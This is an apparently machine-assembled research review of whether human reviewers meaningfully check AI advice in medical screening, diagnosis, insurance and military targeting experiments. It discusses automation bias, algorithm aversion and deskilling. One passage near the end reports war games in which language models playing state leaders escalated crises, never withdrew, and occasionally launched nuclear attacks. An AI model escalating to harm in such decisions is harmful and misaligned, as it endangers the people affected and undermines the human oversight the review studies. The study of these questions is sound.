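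The earlier version tested 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not search the internet, because the answers are online. They averaged 20 per cent, and the best scored 41. Physicians could use reference materials in 2026, which made the comparison fairer, but they still scored less than half as high as the program. However, these were generalists working alone on cases they would normally refer to a specialist.

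Simulated cases also differ from real care in ways that probably favour software. All of the hard cases involve a real illness, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A program that tends to suspect rare diseases would do well on these cases but might send healthy people for biopsies in an ordinary clinic. The gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget, misunderstand or lie. A doctor who sees a patient in person can also judge how ill the patient looks. The results of a simulation do not affect any patient's health. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

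Researchers from Harvard Medical School and the same hospital had already partly addressed this problem in April 2026 by testing an OpenAI model on real emergency patients' records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent for physicians. The model was limited to text, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) also reports.

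These results strengthen the claim that software makes better decisions than physicians in some diagnostic tasks. They do not test the arrangement that Colombia's clause requires, because the physicians in the comparisons did not have the program's advice. However, they suggest that it could become hard for a physician to limit overrides to the cases where the program is weak.

### What the radiologists and the software did in Sweden

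The largest trial of clinicians and AI working together concerns breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, if either sees something suspicious, two radiologists discuss whether to recall the woman for more tests or send her a letter saying she is healthy.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to routine reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for its risk of cancer. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also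 marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still decided which women to recall. About 90 per cent of the mammograms had a single reader, which lowers the average from two readings per woman to 1.1. This roughly matches the 44.3 per cent reduction in readings that *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports.

Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not come with a higher rate of false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other.

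The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would increase. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI routine if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, and 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that halving the radiologists' reading did not make screening much worse on this measure. It does not establish that interval cancers became rarer or show whether fewer women died. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

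A radiologist looked at every mammogram, which seems to satisfy the Colombian rule. But the software decided which women would have one reader instead of two, and nobody approved those decisions. The software resembles the prediabetes program in IMDRF's example, which decides which patients the doctor will not hear about, though a radiologist still saw every case here. A strict interpretation of the rule could require bringing back the second radiologist, which would almost double the reading work.

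Gommers and colleagues had no group in which software worked alone. Karin Dembrower and colleagues (2023) came closer in a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, in which two radiologists and an AI program each read every mammogram. The radiologists did not see the program's results. Any flag sent the case to a discussion between radiologists, so the researchers could count the cancers that each combination would have found:

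| Who could flag a mammogram | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| The program alone | 246 |
| One radiologist and the program | 261 |
| Two radiologists and the program | 269 |

The program alone almost matched two radiologists, and adding a person still helped because the person and the program missed different cancers. Part of the gain comes from having another reader, since anyone added who can flag cases will find something. But the radiologists could not follow the program's lead, because they did not know what it had flagged.

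### Doctors who can consult a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Ethan Goh and colleagues, was the first prominent randomised trial of doctors using a chatbot. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as well as the usual reference sources. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent, compared with 74 for the others, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have access to it.

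That trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The planning of a 2026 trial, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), illustrates the arithmetic. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual threshold for significance, the number of doctors needed is roughly:

*doctors per group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of scores ÷ difference to detect)²*

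The researchers expected a standard deviation of 24 points and wanted to detect a difference of 16, which requires 35 doctors per group. Detecting a difference of five points would require about 360 per group. Giving each doctor several cases reduces the number needed somewhat, but a null result from 50 doctors still does not rule out a useful effect.

Goh and colleagues (2025) did find a benefit in a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, for example which treatment to start. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. A later trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), used a version of GPT designed to compare its own diagnosis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. The 70 clinicians averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources and 82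 or 85 per cent with the program, depending on whether they or the program gave an opinion first. The program alone scored 90 per cent. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews all three trials, notes that clinicians using the model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

A study of skin disease shows where the combination loses accuracy. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered first, then saw a program's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, and only one physician did worse. The published counts make it possible to work out what happened to all 736 decisions:

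| Before the physician saw the advice | Decisions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Physician and program both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the program right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | **736** | **608** |

The program was right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by accepting every answer. They corrected 31 of its 92 mistakes but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly. In most of those 67 cases, the physician ignored good advice. Physicians trusted the program too much in 17 cases, so excessive scepticism was the more common error.

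These were exam questions with one correct answer. Every physician answered without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The program ran on a weaker model than the best models of 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes for physicians to correct, but it would not make wrong answers easier to spot.

### When the advice is wrong

Average accuracy can hide automation bias, because a doctor who follows every recommendation will be as accurate as the software. Experimenters therefore include deliberate mistakes in the recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

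| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. The figures compare mammograms with good and bad advice, rather than radiologists with and without advice, so harder images could explain some of the gap. The advice was also wrong 30 per cent of the time, an error rate that would soon take a real product off the market. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the bias exists than of how many patients it harms.

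Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about the causes. Without advice from a model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a sound model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in everyone over a certain age, lowered it by 11.3 points. The harm was nearly four times the benefit, so if clinicians cannot tell the models apart, a hospital would need to be about 80 per cent sure that its model was sound before expecting the advice to improve accuracy.

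Newer tests with language models give similar results. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted mistakes into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent and the other 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The mistakes lowered scores despite the training, but without an untrained group for comparison, the experiment could not show whether training reduced the effect.

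*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided, while correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely. That figure must refer to odds rather than probability, because accuracy above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold. The review also reports that junior staff and non-specialists follow wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The second finding is awkward for the Colombian rule, because the cases that most need independent judgement are often hard to check.

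*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between specialists' notes from visits with and without the chatbot. They took this as compelling evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. The evidence is weaker than that, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have done anyway. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

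### The meta-analysis of human-AI combinations

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, they found that the combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as text, tended to show gains.

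The result depended on whether people or AI performed better alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time, AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who are better at a task than the software seem to know when to ignore it, whereas people who are worse ignore it at the wrong times. The average covers very different tasks, so it is a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

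Vaccaro and colleagues included studies only up to the middle of 2023, before the trials of doctors with language models. Those trials mostly fit the pattern, since physicians with a model did better than physicians without one but no better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* cites a newer meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with language models also outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. AI is now the stronger partner more often. As it outperforms clinicians on more diagnostic tasks, as it outperformed people on the hotel reviews, fewer of those tasks will offer what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

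Mammography is a partial exception. Dembrower and colleagues had the two readers assess mammograms separately, and the Swedish trial used software to decide which mammograms a second radiologist should read. By contrast, in most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, a person saw an algorithm's answer and then made the final decision, as the Colombian clause prescribes.

### Which remedies worked

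Having doctors judge a case before they see an AI's output might keep the output from biasing them. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague about a disagreement. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders with physicians. Accuracy was 82 per cent when the clinician gave the first opinion and 85 per cent when the program did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging first makes people more independent, but neither study found that it improves accuracy. It also gives an auditor a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the output, which is useful evidence of independent judgement.

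Showing clinicians an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Philipp Tschandl and colleagues (2020) gave 302 clinicians images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI advice. When the AI displayed a probability for each of seven diagnoses, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent. A single probability that the lesion was malignant did not help significantly, perhaps because it gave no information about the alternatives. When the researchers made the probabilities misleading, the clinicians did worse, including the experts. In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from displaying the AI's confidence.

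Explanations also vary in their effect. Jabbour and colleagues added images that highlighted the areas of an X-ray behind the model's answer. This reduced the loss of accuracy from biased advice only from 11.3 to 9.1 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of written explanation in a randomised experiment with radiologists. A step-by-step account of the reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 per cent over no AI support and by 7.2 per cent over an answer alone. It also improved accuracy more than a list of alternative diagnoses did.

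The study by Chanda and colleagues shows how citations offered as an explanation can mislead physicians. When the program was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the program, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. But these physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and that did not protect them from being misled by a convincing citation.

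Software can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) at Google built a system that learns from past cases whether to accept a diagnostic program's answer or defer to a clinician. On British mammograms, it would have reduced false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by 66 per cent. The researchers calculated these results from old readings, and no radiologist worked with the system. Radiologists who receive only the cases that software could not handle may become more careful or more tired.

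Splitting cases between people and software has the best evidence, because the Swedish trial tested a version of it on real patients and found that the share of cancers detected was 6.7 percentage points higher, with 44 per cent less reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, suggests why it might work better than giving clinicians AI advice. They gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with AI predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved the diagnoses, which supports the argument that context matters. The predictions did not improve them on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes,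 it would usually be best to give a case to either a person or the software, rather than to a person assisted by software.

That goes further than the Swedish trial, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial's results therefore cannot show what would happen if software cleared the low-risk mammograms by itself.

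## Experiments on security and military decisions

Evidence on how people use automated advice in security decisions comes from simulations, in which someone identifies an aircraft or approves a pretend strike. Researchers use simulations because they cannot randomly assign real air strikes to different methods of approval, as the Swedish researchers assigned women to different methods of screening. Most participants have been students, officer cadets or online volunteers, although one recent project recruited about 2,000 Israeli military personnel.

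### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, whatever the description.

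People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts come closest to trusting it the right amount.

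The pattern is less certain than the size of the sample suggests. About three-quarters of respondents scored below a third of the maximum for AI background, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the estimate for experts is based on few people. Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. Skill at the task seems to have mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. Respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

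In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in easier rounds, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the survey group 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the survey group hardly distinguished between the two.

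Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right compared with the public's 52 per cent. They also answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, but the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak among people with a moderate background.

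The researchers also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is reliable. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But the cadets had roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and the published count is 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, so there was no advice to reject.

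### Simulated strikes with a random adviser

People deferred far more in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Each participant saw eight aerial photographs, each for about two-thirds of a second. Half were marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

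The robot introduced itself as capable of making mistakes. It did not analyse the photographs, and it disagreed at random with half of the participants' answers.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first identifications | 72.1% | 65.0% |
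| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online group's answers were less accurate than coin tosses would have been. A human made every decision to fire, as the Colombian rule requires, but when a machine with no information disagreed, people usually changed their decisions.

These rates are much higher than the 23 per cent in the aircraft experiment partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. Random advice on a two-way choice disagrees with the first answer about half the time, so 23 per cent of all rounds could be up to 46 per cent of disagreements. The remaining gap may arise because an aircraft's visible features could help someone reject bad advice, whereas the symbol had disappeared before the robot spoke. Participants who changed their minds had rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for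 those who did not.

Participants had some reason to defer. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them how either was doing. Following its advice would have helped if they had been right about its ability. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people will trust an adviser with no track record, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because participants had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the advice.

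A more human appearance made little difference to the machine's influence. A physically present robot was no more persuasive than one on a screen, and participants still changed 65 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were somewhat more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the idea of killing seriously.

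### Officer cadets with a clear view

Officer cadets in Australia largely ignored image-recognition software in an experiment where they could watch the person they might shoot. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, in which 54 cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Some clips had a correct label, made to look like the output of image-recognition software, while others had a wrong label or no label.

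The labels had no statistically significant effect. Cadets made the right decision in about 79 per cent of cases with a correct label, 78 per cent with no label and 76 per cent with a wrong one. The researchers suspected that the videos were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 cadets. Overall accuracy fell from 78 to 69 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

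Ignoring the labels was reasonable because half of them were wrong. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. The clips lasted about 20 seconds, and some cadets felt no urgency. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The cadets' own judgement was not reliable either. In the clear videos of a stranger in military clothing, shown with a wrong label, cadets decided correctly an estimated 94 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the stranger held an unusually shaped camera. They shot the person with the camera about two times in three. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions, even though a good label ought to prevent this kind of mistake.

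### Military personnel and explanations

The experiments closest to real targeting are in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

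In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

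The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a computer's recommendation to a colleague's. It does not show how often they would catch a bad recommendation, because someone who approved too many strikes recommended by both sources would show no preference for either. Testing that would require including recommendations that other evidence contradicts. Likewise, more detail is an improvement only if it helps people tell good targets from bad ones. In the dermatology experiment, citations that seemed to support a wrong answer made physicians more likely to accept it.

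*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of higher-ranking officers, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, about AI for strategic decisions. The survey varied the features of the systems it described, and the officers' trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. But the survey did not test whether officers followed AI advice on a case, and what people say about trust can differ from what they do.

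### Advice about whose lives to risk

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found such a difference among 62 American military cadets. For three months, 41 of the cadets worked through command exercises with a humanoid robot as their assistant, and the other 21 with a human assistant. Then, in an imaginary war, they had to choose how to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about six million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. Three other options were compromises between these two.

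After choosing, the cadets received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Almost half changed their answers, including 20 of the 41 with the robot and 10 of the 21 with the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original choice.

Some cadets in the robot group objected to getting advice from a machine. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet as a group they followed the robot's first recommendation as often as the other cadets followed a person's. Few in either group said they were simply obeying, and most gave their own reasons, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to accept risk.

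Because the dilemma has no agreed answer, the experiment cannot show whether the advice made the decisions worse. It also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking the same question. But the results complicate the argument that having a human decide guarantees that a human weighs the lives at stake, because a cadet can weigh them sincerely and still reach a different answer depending on which consideration appeared last in the machine's advice.

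### Rare errors, workload and time pressure

The advisers in most of these experiments, like the one in the mammography study, were wrong far more often than a usable product would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Experiments with random advice may therefore understate how often people would miss the rare mistakes of a good system. But rare mistakes are hard to study. If the aircraft adviser had been wrong 1 per cent of the time, the 236 cadets together would have seen at most about 24 wrong recommendations over ten rounds each.

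These experiments also do not show what happens when software raises no alarm. The aircraft adviser gave its advice only after the person had answered, so Kahn and colleagues could measure the mistakes people made by following advice, but not the threats they missed because nothing prompted them to look. An agency using the traveller-screening program described earlier would need to know about both.

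Experiments have only partly tested the effect of time pressure. In the aircraft experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in harder rounds. But those rounds had both shorter time limits and more heavily hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. None of these experiments varied workload. Shereshevsky imagines software that produces 50 targets a day where a traditional process might find 100 a year, whereas participants in the aircraft, missile and video tasks judged 10 or 12 cases each. There appears to be no published experiment in which working intelligence analysts received deliberately wrong advice from AI.

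The comparison with medicine is limited for similar reasons. In both fields, wrong advice can pull people away from answers they would otherwise have got right. But the medical researchers often tested qualified doctors, and several compared doctors using the program with the program alone. The aircraft and missile experiments used an invented adviser that was no better than chance, so they cannot show whether a human reviewer would improve on a capable targeting system, which is the question most relevant to a rule that only humans may decide.

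No lives are at stake in these simulations, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. An officer facing a real strike might check more carefully, or might defer to the software to share the blame. Tasks with known correct answers make mistakes easy to count, but they leave out much of the job, such as judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

### Language models in war games

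Researchers use war games, which have no set correct answers, to study judgement in a crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared national security experts with language models in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. Players recommended a response to the President and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then made another decision as the crisis developed. The study found differences in how the experts and the models behaved, but it predates the current generation of models and is now mainly of historical interest.

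*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on games in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. *AI Arms and Influence* concludes that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating.

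These models played leaders rather than advising them, and no real population was at risk in the games. Newer models may also behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, but a model's tendencies alone cannot show how much its advice would influence an official.

No published experiment appears to have tested how a current language model influences officials' decisions in a simulated nuclear crisis by comparing officials who have one with officials who don't. The study by Tossell and colleagues gives some reason for concern, since half of its cadets changed a choice about millions of lives after one written recommendation.

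## What happened when health systems used algorithms

Hospitals and insurers have used algorithms on many real patients, and their records cover things that short experiments leave out, such as rare errors, full workloads and habits that form over months. But these records rarely allow fair comparisons. A hospital that buys a program may also hire nurses or retrain its staff that year, and any of these changes could explain what happens to its patients afterwards.

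### Sepsis alerts on the ward

The Epic Sepsis Model is a real counterpart of the hypothetical sepsis alert. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test of the sepsis alert on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The alert caught only 33 per cent of septic patients, its specificity was 83 per cent, and 12 per cent of its alarms were correct, according to a summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. These rates imply an alarm in about 18 per cent of hospitalisations and about seven false alarms for every correct one.

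Researchers often measure the performance of such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the model's was 0.63 in Michigan. Results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was probably a weakness, because a high score could mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

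Epic released a second version in 2022, which it can tune to each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. In each system they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of septic patients:

| Health system | AUC | Specificity | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before clinicians acted |
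|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The new version did better than the old one everywhere, but about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make the remaining ones more accurate.

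The 60 per cent figure also excludes the 30 per cent of septic patients in Michigan who met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model cannot score such patients reliably. Counting them as missed would lower its sensitivity there to about 42 per cent.

Wong and colleagues could count a patient as septic only if someone eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the results leave out septic patients whom both the software and the staff missed. An alarm may also prompt staff to place those orders, which would make the alarm look correct. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

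An alert's accuracy does not show whether it saves lives. In a study of a rival alert called TREWS, deaths among 6,877 septic patients were 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians may respond fastest when the illness is obvious or the ward is well staffed, so the faster response may not have caused the difference. A randomised trial by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing Epic's alerts to doctors and pharmacists for only some of 598 emergency patients. The patients whose alerts were shown received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. One small trial is not conclusive, but it suggests that even a mediocre alert can help when someone is responsible for responding to it.

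### Colonoscopy after doctors get used to AI

Doctors who work with good software every day may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

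The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. The doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes are unlikely to explain it.

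Workload is a more plausible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may also have changed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier rate, even though AI usually increases detection in trials. This suggests that loss of skill was not the only cause. However, the centres assigned AI by examination date, so doctors probably did not reserve it for particular patients.

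If the loss of skill is real, using a program would gradually make people worse at catching its mistakes, which would weaken any rule that relies on them to do so. A hospital could check for this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking what they find. The study is a good reason to run such checks, but it is not strong enough to justify withdrawing the software.

### Insurers' algorithms and the clinician's signature

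UnitedHealth Group is the largest American seller of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded benefits to older people. In 2020 it bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital and gives a target discharge date. Former patients and their families sued in 2023, alleging that the company let the program override doctors.

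The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at 91, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that Lokken had physical therapy, that it denied coverage and did not cover the services he received afterward, and that he appealed. It denies nearly all the accusations about its conduct.

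Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports the plaintiffs' claims that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the program's projections, and that some patients had to pay up to $70,000 for further care. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT had earlier reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the projected days. For a stay projected at 20 days, an employee could depart from the projection by only about five hours. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide. The Colombian clause uses the same word, so a company could claim to comply even if its staff had almost no freedom to disagree with the tool.

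The plaintiffs base their claim of a 90 per cent error rate on appeals. They allege that patients win more than nine in ten appeals, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 refusals that nobody had examined again. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the error rate among the other refusals could be much lower. But some patients may be too ill to appeal, so the lack of an appeal does not show that a refusal was right.

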